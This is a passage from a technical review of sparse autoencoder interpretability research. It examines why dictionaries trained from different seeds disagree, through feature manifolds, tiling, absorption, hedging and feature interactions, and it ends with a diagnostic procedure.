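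Orphans can arise when several latents are active at each point, but a plane has too few dimensions to produce low-cosine ones. For example, three atoms 120 degrees apart, with two active at a time, can represent a circle exactly, and each atom in a rotated copy has a cosine of at least 0.5 with its nearest original atom. Axes become almost unmatchable only in about 15 or more dimensions, by the calculation in the previous section. Low-cosine orphans therefore require higher-dimensional structure than the published circles and helices, or have another cause.

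The effect of width also counts against simple tilings. If latents formed a simple tiling, wider dictionaries should match better, because the cosine between two tilings approaches 1 as the number of tiles grows. In SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained on vectors from Google's Gemini, the share of latents with a match in another seed instead fell from 91.8% with 512 latents to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the widest SAEs also had twice as many active latents.

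### When a few atoms are enough

Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about capture. Let μ be the dictionary's mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two atoms. Suppose that some group of r atoms spans exactly the manifold's subspace, and that

μ < 1/(2r − 1).

If the reconstruction error on the manifold is at most λ, a sparse solver such as OMP captures the manifold to within a constant times λ. As with restricted isometry, a small μ prevents the difference between two sparse codes from nearly cancelling out, so a sparse code that puts much weight outside the group cannot closely reconstruct the right point.

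For a circle, the theorem requires μ to be below 1/3. Neighbouring atoms in a tiling of eight have a cosine of 0.71, so the theorem does not apply to any dictionary that contains such a tiling. It also excludes the opposite atoms that non-negative latents need to represent a circle around the origin. The theorem concerns only the subspace, since atoms rotated together within the subspace span it equally well. It shows that capture is possible with a suitable dictionary, but it does not show that training finds one.

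To see what training finds, they built a synthetic benchmark of 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, with six variants each of eight shapes, including line segments, circles, spheres, tori and Möbius strips. Each activation was a sum of points from four of the manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms and k from 3 to 25 on two million of these activations. To score how well an SAE captured each manifold, they chose r atoms and measured how much of the manifold's variance those atoms explained with the SAE's own codes.

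The score peaked near k = 4. With a smaller k, unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and with a larger k, many redundant latents fired at each point. A peak at such a small k is surprising. The shapes span about 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four manifolds at once should take 10 or 11 active latents, but k = 4 allows only one per manifold. The score probably gives partial credit for coarse tilings.

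### Manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B

To test real activations, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs, including L1, TopK and JumpReLU, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They then added atoms one at a time to see how many it took to reconstruct each manifold. On average, explained variance kept rising until there were well more atoms than dimensions. Some of this excess is unavoidable, since non-negative latents can need two atoms per dimension. But individual latents also fired on limited, overlapping stretches of each manifold, so the SAEs appear to dilute the manifolds instead of capturing them.

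The helix of years may instead be two simpler features added together, in which case the SAEs' separation of them may be correct. Many latents for years tracked the last digit and fired every ten years, while others tracked the decade. The last digit and the decade vary almost independently, and Engels and colleagues define a feature with two independent parts as reducible.

### Grouping latents by co-activation

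However an SAE represents a manifold, researchers have to work out which latents belong to it. Cosine similarity finds latents that each cover a narrow part of the manifold, because neighbouring latents point in similar directions, but it misses latents that span the manifold as perpendicular axes.

Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by when they fire. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets:

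p(s) ∝ exp(sum over pairs of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + sum over i of hᵢsᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j depend on each other after the model controls for all the other latents. A captured manifold should give positive couplings, because its latents fire together. A shattered one should give negative couplings, because each latent excludes the others, and a diluted one should give a mixture. The method therefore looks for groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign, then checks that the codes within each group have only a few main directions.

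In the synthetic benchmark, the groups were clearest for k between about 8 and 16, which fits the estimate of 10 or 11 latents better than the peak in the capture score does. On Llama, the test compared five measures of similarity on three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) with three latents each. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that the other does, separated the manifolds most clearly, while cosine similarity and ordinary correlation failed. This test was small, with only nine latents, but the full procedure also recovered temperature, colours and political bias without labels, along with a new group of latents for measurement error in scientific text.

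The method has two weaknesses. A zero coupling implies independence only if every combination of active latents can occur, and TopK rules out most combinations by fixing how many latents are active. Exclusion between rare latents is also hard to detect. If two unrelated latents each fire once per thousand tokens, they fire together about once per million, so a million tokens without a joint firing is almost no evidence that they tile the same manifold.

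### Evidence across seeds

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dictionaries vary between runs because several bases or tilings can represent the same manifold equally well. This is an inference, since they report no comparison of SAEs that differ only in seed.

They compared SAEs of different designs and settings using optimal transport, which finds the way to move one set of points onto another with the least total movement. The atoms aligned weakly, the codes on random text aligned only slightly better, and the codes for points on a single manifold aligned strongly. This pattern would be expected if the runs described one shape in different ways, but the strong alignment would probably appear whatever made the atoms differ, because any two SAEs that reconstruct a manifold accurately must have codes that preserve much of its shape. The atoms may also have aligned weakly because the SAEs had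 different objectives.

The circle example supports their suggestion for codes, at least for manifolds that really are continuous, but not for low-cosine orphans. A direct test would be to train several seeds of one design and check whether the active sets of latents for colours, say, overlap less than those of equally common latents for discrete concepts.

### When tiling uses up the latents

Manifolds could also cause disagreement indirectly, by taking latents away from other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as a division of N latents among features. If feature i is present in a share pᵢ of inputs and has nᵢ latents, the total loss is

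p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + ….

Each latent added to represent a manifold reduces the reconstruction error a little more, whereas a single latent removes all of the error for a discrete feature.

Increasing the number of atoms on the circle from 8 to 24 lowers its error by 0.044. The 16 extra latents could instead represent 16 discrete features of the same strength, removing an error of 1 from each. Refining the circle is the better use of these latents only if the circle occurs more than about 360 times as often as each of those features.

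That ratio is not unusual, because some features are far more common than others. Suppose the features, ordered from common to rare, have frequencies proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on each falls as n^−β. The best division gives feature i a number of latents proportional to

i^−(1+α)/(1+β).

If α is smaller than β, the number of features learned grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the exponent is below −1, so most latents go to the first few features however large N is, and the number of features learned grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). In a simulation where α was 0.5 and only the most common feature was a manifold, with a very small β, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

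Low-dimensional manifolds seem unlikely to absorb most of an SAE's latents when one latent serves each point. If n latents tile a surface with D intrinsic dimensions, the width of each tile shrinks as n^(−1/D). The error shrinks as the width squared, so it falls as n^(−β) with β = 2/D. A circle has β = 2, and with α = 0.5 a surface would need more than four intrinsic dimensions for tiling to absorb most of the latents. Michaud and colleagues measured a much lower β, about 0.05, for L1 SAEs on spheres in six to eight dimensions, where the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. Their loss includes the sparsity penalty, which does not vanish as the tiles get finer.

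The value of α for real features is uncertain. Michaud and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on how quickly latent frequencies fall with rank in two Gemma Scope SAEs. But the slopes they measured were −0.57 and −0.74, and in their model the slope is −(1+α), which would make α negative. Those slopes would mean that rare features occur often enough to keep their latents, though they are only weak evidence because latents need not correspond to features one to one.

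The strongest evidence against the problem comes from manifolds whose points vary in distance from the origin. When this distance ranged from 0.5 to 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from additional latents after about two per dimension, and apparently learned pairs of opposite axes. Real features probably vary in this way too, since the circles that Engels and colleagues found were closer to cones, with an extra direction for intensity.

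A likely reason is that these encoders use fixed thresholds. Suppose a latent fires within 22.5 degrees of its atom when the input has length 1. With the same threshold, it fires within 62 degrees at length 2 and never fires at length 0.5. The latent therefore cannot cover the same part of the curve at every input length. A TopK encoder avoids this problem because the nearest atom has the largest inner product at any length. Michaud and colleagues tested only L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, so their result may not hold for TopK.

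They also looked for tiling in trained dictionaries, where neighbouring atoms should have cosines close to 1. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, few atoms had such close neighbours. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined, all of those neighbours were dead. On Inception-v1, an image model, many more atoms had close neighbours, though these may be duplicates. The check works best for low-dimensional manifolds, since by a rough calculation, even 10,000 well-spaced atoms on a sphere in eight dimensions would have nearest-neighbour cosines of only about 0.8 to 0.9.

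If manifolds do use up latents, they could produce real orphans. The rarest features an SAE has room to learn are about as common as the ones it narrowly misses, so swapping one for another hardly changes the loss. Two runs with different seeds could then divide the same manifold in nearly the same way but use their last latents for different rare features, whose atoms would have no counterpart in the other run.

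## Concepts that are nested or that interact

The ambiguities in the last two sections come from single features that take several atoms to describe. Features with one direction each can also be ambiguous if one of them never occurs without another. Every text about border collies is also about dogs, so the feature "border collie" (the child) is active only when the feature "dog" (the parent) is. The uniqueness proof isolates a feature by comparing inputs that share only that feature. Two texts about border collies also share the dog feature, so the proof can't isolate the child.

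### One parent atom, many child atoms

Let z₁ and a₁ be the parent's value and direction, and z₂ and a₂ the child's. For any number t,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + tz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − ta₁).

The right-hand side keeps the parent atom and replaces the child atom with a₂ − ta₁. On inputs without the child, z₂ is zero, so the codes don't change. The codes stay non-negative as long as t is no lower than minus the smallest ratio z₁/z₂ among inputs that contain the child. Every such t gives a dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly. Inputs that contain only the parent determine the parent's direction, but the data determine the child's direction only to within a plane, so they leave open how much of the "dog" direction belongs in the "border collie" atom.

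Suppose border collies could also occur without dogs. A negative t would then fail on those inputs, and a positive t would need an extra latent for them, so sparsity would select t = 0.

The table covers the case where a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular, all atoms have length 1, and both features are present with value 1. The child's latent exceeds 1 when t is not zero because the SAE has to shrink the longer atom to length 1.

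| t | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Sum | Active latents | Cosine of child atom with a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 | 2.62 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 3.41 | 2 | 0.71 |

An L1 penalty favours the lowest t that the data allow, because lowering t always reduces the parent's latent by more than it can raise the child's, whatever the features' strengths or the angle between them. At t = −1 the child atom points halfway between the two features and the parent's latent is inactive. This is the merged atom from the first section, but here it needs no extra place in the dictionary because the child never occurs alone.

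The TopK loss is the same in every row of the table if k leaves room for both latents. The rows differ only when other features compete for the slots. Then t = −1 does best, because it frees a slot for another feature. Values close to −1 do nearly as well, since dropping the parent's latent leaves a squared error of only (1 + t)².

When slots are plentiful, two TopK runs can therefore reach the same loss with different child atoms. If one run ends at t = −1 and the other at t = 1, their parent atoms are identical, but their child atoms, a₂ + a₁ and a₂ − a₁, are perpendicular. Both runs succeeded, even though each has a child atom with no counterpart in the other.

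This may be one reason why L1 runs agreed more than TopK runs on GPT-2. The L1 penalty pushes every seed towards the same end of the range, while TopK leaves t wherever training stops. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the difference. If it does, the L1 runs agree on a distorted answer, in which the "border collie" atom includes "dog" and the "dog" latent does not activate on border collies. Someone who used that latent to find texts about dogs would miss the ones about border collies with every seed.

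### Absorption in toy data

Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on inputs where a more specific one fires. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues demonstrated it in *A is for Absorption* (2024) with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each with value 1 when active. They trained L1 SAEs with four latents on 100 million activations. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did. The latent for feature 0 kept the right atom but stopped firing when feature 1 was present, and the atom for feature 1 became the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

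Their proof that absorption lowers the L1 loss uses the part of the family above with t between −1 and 0. The proof doesn't fix the atoms' lengths, so the sum of the latents falls from 2 to 1 rather than to 1.41.

Exact zeros require a constant ratio between the parent's value and the child's. When Chanin and colleagues gave the parent's value a variance of 0.1, they got partial absorption. With both features at 1, the child's latent was 1.27 and the parent's was 0.22, which matches the identity at t = −0.78. With the parent at 0.90, its latent was 0.12, which also matches, and with the parent at 0.75, its latent was zero. The SAE apparently stopped short of t = −1 because a lower t would cause errors on more inputs where the parent is weak.

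Strict nesting isn't necessary either. In another test, the child appeared without its parent in 5% of its occurrences. The latents for an input with both features were 1.05 and 0.67, which corresponds to t of about −0.32. With this t, the child atom leaves about 9% of the squared length unexplained when the child occurs alone. Such inputs were rare enough that the reduction in the penalty outweighed the added error.

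Chanin and colleagues also found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs and has no L1 penalty. The data had 12 features, including one nested pair. On average, 2.14 features were active per input, but the SAE could use an average of only two latents. If the child's latent also covers the parent, the average number needed drops to 1.90, which is within the limit. This agrees with the argument that TopK favours absorption when slots are scarce. It does not test the prediction that t is free when slots are plentiful, which would require repeating the experiment with a larger k and several seeds.

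### Absorption in language models

To study language models, Chanin and colleagues used the task of naming a word's first letter, where the correct answers are known. They trained linear classifiers to predict the letter from the model's activations, then looked for the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to each classifier. In one SAE from the Gemma Scope collection, a latent appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", where a latent for the word "short" activated instead.

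That latent's atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's direction, about a fifth of the cosine for the main S latent, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the classifier's direction from the atom, setting the latent to zero had little effect. The "short" latent had therefore taken over the information that the S latent normally carries.

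To measure how often this happens, they took words that the classifier got right but for which all the main latents for the letter were inactive. They counted a case of absorption if one other latent pointed slightly towards the classifier's direction and affected the answer far more than any other latent did. They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK designs. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. The count is conservative because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. They measured absorption only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by layer 18 the model has moved the first letter's information to another token.

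The effect of width may eventually stop, because Peng and colleagues predict that large enough SAEs with suitable sparsity recover both the parent and child concepts.

The identity depends only on when features occur, so the child need not be a kind of the parent in meaning. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found a latent for political words such as "Republican" that fired only when a latent for times such as "morning" also fired. The time latent was only weakly active on the political words, which leaves a narrow range for negative t but does not limit positive t.

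### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption requires a latent for the child. If the dictionary is too narrow to have one, the parent's atom may include part of the child instead. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this hedging in *Feature Hedging* (2025). It happens because representing two features imperfectly can leave less reconstruction error than representing one perfectly and ignoring the other.

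They trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features. In the nested case, the parent was active in 25% of inputs, and the child in a fifth of those. The latent mixed in the child at about a quarter of the parent's strength, in both the encoder and the decoder. A short calculation gives almost the same answer. For an SAE with a tied encoder and no biases, the best atom is the direction with the largest mean squared projection. If m is the ratio of the child's part to the parent's, this atom maximises

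(0.20 + 0.05(1 + m)²) / (1 + m²),

which peaks at m = 0.24.

A stronger L1 penalty did not remove the child from the latent in the nested case, because adding some of the child to the encoder direction does not make the latent fire on any more inputs. A strong penalty did remove it when the child could also occur alone but was more common with the parent. When the two features tended to avoid each other, the latent included a negative amount of the missing feature, and the penalty again made no difference. An SAE with two latents learned the true features in both of these correlated cases. Hedging thus needs only correlated features and too few latents to represent them, while absorption needs something close to nesting.

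To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents to a copy of each, and trained both versions on another 250 million. If the old atoms contained parts of features that had no latents of their own, the new latents should take over those parts, and the old atoms should change along the directions of the new ones. The old atoms changed more along these directions than along random ones at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, but the effect was much larger at 4,096 and below. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs, as expected if the L1 penalty discourages mixtures of positively correlated features.

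Making the dictionary narrower to reduce absorption therefore tends to increase hedging. Matryoshka SAEs have the same drawback. They reduce absorption by training the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, which makes those latents a narrow SAE.

### When the parent replaces its children

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also study "absorption" in *HiPACE*, but they use the word for nearly the opposite outcome, in which a shared parent atom replaces the children's atoms. Their example is a dictionary with an atom for fruit but none for apples, bananas or pears.

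They assume that each child has direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the shared parent direction, rᵢ is specific to the child, and all of these are perpendicular with length 1. If k children are active, the activation is kv plus α times the sum of their specific directions. The objective charges λ for every active latent, whatever its size. The SAE can then describe the activation in two pure ways:

- With one atom per child, the error is zero and the cost is λk.
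- With the parent atom alone, the error is α²k and the sparsity cost is λ.

The parent atom is cheaper when λ exceeds

α²k/(k − 1).

For α = 1, the boundary is 2 when two children are active and 1.33 when four are. Having more children active favours the parent atom, because one latent then replaces more of them.

The atoms v + αrᵢ represent the children exactly and contain the parent's direction, so no parent latent fires. Chanin and colleagues would call a dictionary of these atoms absorbed, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat it as the alternative to absorption. Raising the sparsity penalty can therefore increase absorption in both senses. It first moves the parent's direction into the children's atoms and then, if the penalty is high enough, removes the children.

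The formula predicted the change-over to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings, but that check compared the two costs directly, without training an SAE. In a stronger test, trained TopK SAEs switched within one step of the predicted number of active latents in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries kept a parent atom alongside atoms for the children's specific directions.

Zhang and colleagues took families of nouns from WordNet, a lexical database, and measured how much better the atoms of a Pythia-160M SAE matched a family's shared direction than its members' directions. On families they had not used to design the measure, its partial correlation with the predicted order was −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. Random groupings of nouns did not reproduce this result. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the two layers use different ways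 of computing the shared direction, chosen on earlier families. The family-level measure also replaced a preregistered one that turned out to depend mostly on family size.

Zhang and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of 0.94 between the encoder and decoder directions of the latents they examined, and they argue that hedging therefore cannot explain their result. But hedging as Chanin and colleagues describe it affects the encoder and decoder alike, so a high similarity does not exclude it. The similarity is better evidence against absorption in the earlier sense, which makes the two directions differ.

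### Does nesting make seeds disagree?

Absorption and hedging are biases of the objective, and they don't necessarily make runs disagree. In the toy examples, the L1 loss has a single best value of t and one hedging latent has a single best atom, so training should reach the same distorted dictionary from every seed. Likewise, the boundary in *HiPACE* determines which of two dictionaries is better, except where their objective values are equal.

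Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption is not the main reason their seeds disagreed. Absorption becomes more common as fewer latents are active and as training continues, but both changes made their seeds agree more. Only the effect of width fits the absorption explanation, since wider SAEs absorb more and agree less. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, though they note that the standard metric may not suit SAEs trained on feedforward outputs. A similar argument counts against hedging as the main reason, because hedging is worst in narrow dictionaries, where seeds agree most.

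But their argument does not rule out nesting as a cause. It relies on the assumption that more absorption means more disagreement, whereas under TopK, runs are most likely to agree on full absorption. When k is small, there are few slots, which pushes every run towards t = −1, but t can vary when k is large. The nested family therefore predicts that agreement falls as k grows, as Paulo and Belrose observed.

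Paulo and Belrose's comparison of encoders and decoders is better evidence against nesting. Consider two runs with perpendicular features, one at t = −1 and the other at t = 0. The simplest encoder for the parent's latent takes the inner product with a₁ + ta₂, and the one for the child's latent uses a₂ for every t. The parent's atoms then have a cosine of 1 between runs, while its encoder directions have a cosine of 0.71. For the child, the encoder directions have a cosine of 1 and the atoms 0.71. Nesting should thus produce many latents whose encoders match but whose decoders don't, or the reverse. Paulo and Belrose found instead that encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated, and that when the encoder and decoder matchings disagreed, both cosines were usually low. This evidence is not decisive, because an encoder with thresholds can compute the same codes in other ways.

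Real absorption also seems too small to create orphans. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues detected had a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with the parent's direction. Removing a component of 0.15 from an atom leaves a vector whose cosine with the original is 0.99, so two runs that differed only in whether the atom absorbed its parent would match almost perfectly. A child atom could move further by absorbing many parents. For example, "short" is an adjective, a five-letter word and a word that starts with S. But even with eight equal components of 0.12, the cosine would still be 0.94.

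Nesting probably affects the codes more than the atoms. The S latent fails to fire on "short" only if the SAE has a latent for "short". If one run learns such a latent and another uses its last latents for different rare words, the two S latents will have nearly identical atoms but will fail to fire on different words. Chanin and colleagues found that the letters with the most absorption varied widely between SAEs, but those SAEs also differed in sparsity, layer and width. Comparing seeds would show whether the S latent fails to fire on the same words when only the initial weights change.

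### Interactions as children of two parents

The linear sparse model also fails when the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a vision network represents "red" by a₁ and "triangle" by a₂, and adds a further vector b when an image shows a red triangle:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₁z₂b.

An ordinary SAE can still reconstruct this exactly by treating the product z₁z₂ as a third feature with direction b. The product is nonzero only when both features are active, so it is a child of both. The third atom can therefore include any amount of either parent:

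x = (z₁ + sz₁z₂)a₁ + (z₂ + tz₁z₂)a₂ + z₁z₂(b − sa₁ − ta₂).

Again the codes only have to stay non-negative. If both features have the value 1 when present, s and t can each take any value from −1 upwards. With three perpendicular directions of length 1, a red triangle has the following codes:

| s, t | Third atom, before rescaling | Active latents | Sum of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | b | 3 | 3 |
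| −1, 0 | a₁ + b | 2 | 2.41 |
| 0, −1 | a₂ + b | 2 | 2.41 |
| −1, −1 | a₁ + a₂ + b | 1 | 1.73 |

The last dictionary has a single "red triangle" atom, and its "red" and "triangle" latents are inactive whenever the two concepts occur together. An L1 penalty favours this dictionary for the same reason that it favours absorption. TopK with three free slots does not distinguish between the four dictionaries. With two slots, the first dictionary fails but the other three are still tied, so one run might fold "red" into the third atom and another might fold in "triangle".

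The atoms can differ more when a concept has two parents than when it has one. The cosine between the atoms b and a₁ + a₂ + b is 0.58, below the usual threshold for a match. If b is half as long as a₁ and a₂, the cosine falls to 0.33. Interactions could therefore produce orphans with low cosines, but nobody has shown that they do, and the evidence from the encoders applies here too.

If features are only present or absent, the activations are the same whether "red" and "triangle" interact or a separate "red triangle" concept occurs exactly when both do. Graded values make it possible to test for an interaction, because its coefficient should equal the product of the coefficients for "red" and "triangle". But they also make it impossible to silence both parents exactly, so absorption would be partial.

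A set of 4,096 features contains about 8.4 million pairs. Even if only a small share of these pairs interact, an ordinary SAE cannot have a separate atom for each interacting pair, and different runs may learn atoms for different pairs.

### Why a nonlinear decoder needs constraints

Letting the decoder represent interactions directly does not by itself restore uniqueness, and a result from independent component analysis (ICA) shows why. Linear ICA recovers independent, non-Gaussian sources up to order and scale. If the mixture can be any nonlinear function, independence no longer determines the sources. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) attributes the general result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen, who showed in 1999 that any random vector with a positive density can be written as a nonlinear mixture of independent sources.

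Their result uses a construction due to Darmois, which is simple in two dimensions. Given a point (x₁, x₂), let y₁ be the share of the data whose first coordinate is below x₁. Among points with the same first coordinate, let y₂ be the share whose second coordinate is below x₂. Then y₁ and y₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever process produced the data. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that this works even if the original sources were not independent, and that y₁ and y₂ are generally still mixtures of those sources.

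There are infinitely many other solutions. For example, one can replace y₂ with the fractional part of y₂ + g(y₁) for any function g. The result is still uniform and independent of y₁, but each choice of g gives a different second source. The nested identity has a similar form, since it adds a multiple of one variable to another and adjusts the decoder to compensate.

Restrictions on the mixing process can restore uniqueness. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that, under assumptions about the mixing process alone, the sources are determined up to order and a separate invertible transformation of each. Another approach requires small changes in different sources to move the data in perpendicular directions, which excludes the Darmois solutions.

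These results do not apply directly to SAEs, whose latents are sparse and need not be independent. But they show that a more flexible decoder creates more ways to fit the same data, so it matters which of them the decoder's design rules out.

### SAEs with polynomial and bilinear decoders

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the ordinary encoder and add products of two and three latents to the decoder. Their motivating example is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can give the name its own atom, or combine atoms for "star" and "coffee" and lose the distinction between the company and a text that merely mentions both. In their design, the reconstruction is

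x̂ = b′ + (sum of hᵢbᵢ) + λ₂(sum of hᵢhⱼbᵢⱼ) + λ₃(sum of hᵢhⱼhₗbᵢⱼₗ).

The vector bᵢⱼ is the extra contribution when latents i and j are active together, so the effect of a latent depends on which others are active. Storing a separate vector for every pair would take far too many parameters, so the decoder projects the code onto a few directions, typically 64 for the products, and multiplies the projected values. On GPT-2, this adds only about 3% to the parameter count.

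Koromilas and colleagues require the projection directions to be perpendicular, partly to make the model identifiable. This can limit the choice of axes in the space of interactions, but it doesn't determine whether a compound should have its own latent. With λ₂ and λ₃ set to zero, the design is an ordinary SAE, so it still allows every dictionary available to an ordinary SAE, including the one with a "red triangle" atom.

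That atom is even the sparser option. In the example above, a polynomial decoder can reconstruct a red triangle from the "red" and "triangle" latents, whose activations sum to 2, while the compound atom needs only one latent with an activation of 1.73. The interaction terms have the advantage only when the dictionary is too narrow for all the compounds, because they can represent many combinations without a separate latent for each.

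Across four language models, the polynomial SAEs improved the F1 score of classifiers trained on the latents by about 8% on average, at similar reconstruction error. The learned interaction weights had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the latents occurred together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE latents, so the interactions do not just reflect which latents fire together. Arbitrary weights would also have a low correlation, so the steering experiments are more informative. Adding the interaction directions to activations in these experiments moved the model's output towards the meaning of the compound.

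The bilinear autoencoders in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) reconstruct the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of coordinates in the activation x. The simplest latent is the squared inner product (wᵢᵀx)², and more complex ones add or subtract several such squares. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), an earlier account of the design, notes that these latents are symmetric about the origin. One latent can therefore cover both a direction and its opposite, which takes two atoms in an ordinary SAE.

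For the ambiguity studied here, though, this change may make matters worse. If the activation is just z₁a₁ + z₂a₂, with no interaction, then

xxᵀ = z₁²a₁a₁ᵀ + z₂²a₂a₂ᵀ + z₁z₂(a₁a₂ᵀ + a₂a₁ᵀ).

The last term is active only when both features are active, so it is a child of both, and the same two-parameter family arises again. A bilinear autoencoder has this ambiguity for every pair of features that occur together, even if the network only adds them.

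Dooms and colleagues trained bilinear autoencoders with different assumptions about the shapes of features. The autoencoders recovered the same subspace of the activations but had disjoint dictionaries. One reason may be that the reconstruction of xxᵀ depends on the encoder matrix W only through WᵀW. Rotating the latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged, as in the earlier PCA example, so only the sparsity terms and the restrictions on each latent can select the individual atoms. The comparison varies the assumptions rather than the seed, so it doesn't show how much two runs of one design would differ.

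Nobody appears to have published a comparison across seeds for either polynomial or bilinear decoders, so it is unknown whether modelling interactions makes dictionaries more reproducible. The polynomial design is easier to test because the same code can train it with and without the interaction terms. If interactions cause much of the disagreement, dictionaries trained from different seeds should agree more when the terms are included, at the same width, k and reconstruction error. Any gain would probably be largest in narrow dictionaries, which have the least room for compound atoms.

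## Deciding which cause explains a disagreement

Two runs can disagree for several reasons at once. Some atoms may be rotated axes, some may belong to dead latents, and some may represent concepts that the other run left out. The procedure below therefore checks the runs as a whole first, then looks for a cause separately in each group, or block, of disputed atoms.

1. Compare the runs' losses on the same held-out tokens, leave out dead latents, and train longer. If the losses differ or agreement is still rising, repair the training first.
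2. Use the same training recipe on synthetic data built from independent one-dimensional features. Any disagreement there comes from the recipe.
3. Compare atoms and codes separately. If the atoms match but the active sets do not, suspect tiling, nesting or the encoder.
4. Group the disputed atoms into blocks by co-activation, and compare the overlap between corresponding blocks with chance.
5. Check the sign of co-activation within each block, then retrain with other widths, other values of k, and a small L1 penalty.
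6. Test whatever explanation is left by swapping blocks between runs, following a path between them, or building the suspected structure into synthetic data.

### What to expect under each cause

The table applies to TopK SAEs with non-negative latents and enough active slots, unless otherwise noted. In it, r is the dimension of the subspace. Most entries follow from the derivations in the last three sections. The last row covers a dictionary too small for all the features, where each run keeps a different set of rare features.

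| Cause | Loss difference | Longer training | Cosine of matched atoms | Overlap of active sets | Overlap of subspaces | Co-activation | Changing width, k or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed training | Often unequal, can tie | Helps unless runs are stuck | Any; near chance if dead | Usually low | Often low | No fixed sign | Restarts or a better encoder lower the loss |
| Rotation | None | No effect | At least 1/√r | Moderate; at least 0.6 in a plane | Near 1 | Positive between axes, negative between opposites | Persists under L1; many more atoms if k is below r |
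| Crowding | Small or none | May help slowly | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Above chance | Mixed | A better encoder may help |
| Tiling | None | No effect | High | 0.33 to 1 | Near 1 | Negative | Width raises cosines, not active-set overlap |
| Nesting | None | No effect | Parent near 1, child varies | Child near 1, parent varies | Near 1 with parent included | Positive, or negative if absorbed | L1 or scarce slots bring agreement |
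| Interaction | None | No effect | Parents near 1, compound varies | Compound near 1, parents vary | Near 1 with parents included | Positive, or negative if absorbed | L1 brings agreement; scarce slots can leave ties |
| Too few atoms | Very small | Little effect | Near chance | Near 0 | Near chance | No fixed sign | A wider dictionary holds both runs' atoms |

High subspace overlap is good evidence that two runs describe the same part of the activations, but it cannot distinguish between rotation, tiling, nesting and interaction. The sign of co-activation is more useful for telling them apart. Under nesting or interaction, this sign can differ between runs, because a parent's latent may fire with the child's in one run and be inactive when the child's fires in the other.

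Varying k, the number of active latents, can also help identify a subspace. In a synthetic test by Dalili and Mahdavi, TopK SAEs with k = 64 used about 32 atoms for a 16-dimensional feature and about 8 for a four-dimensional one. Both counts are two atoms per dimension, which is what pairs of opposite axes would give. With k = 32, the SAEs used about 647 atoms for the 16-dimensional feature but still about 8 for the four-dimensional one. A block that splits into many more atoms as k falls probably fills a subspace of many dimensions.

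### Why equal losses are not enough

If two dictionaries are structurally ambiguous, both reach the best possible loss, so their losses must be equal. Equal losses don't prove structural ambiguity, because two runs can fall short of the best possible loss by the same amount, and nobody knows what that loss is for real activations.

In an example adapted from Tang and colleagues, four dog breeds have perpendicular directions e₁ to e₄ and appear one at a time with value 1. An SAE is trained in two runs, each with four latents, two of them dead. In run A, one live latent represents border collies (e₁). The other live latent fires for the remaining three breeds, and its atom is the average of their directions. Each of those three breeds has a squared error of ⅔, for a total of 2. In run B, huskies (e₂) have their own latent and the other three breeds share one, so the total is again 2.

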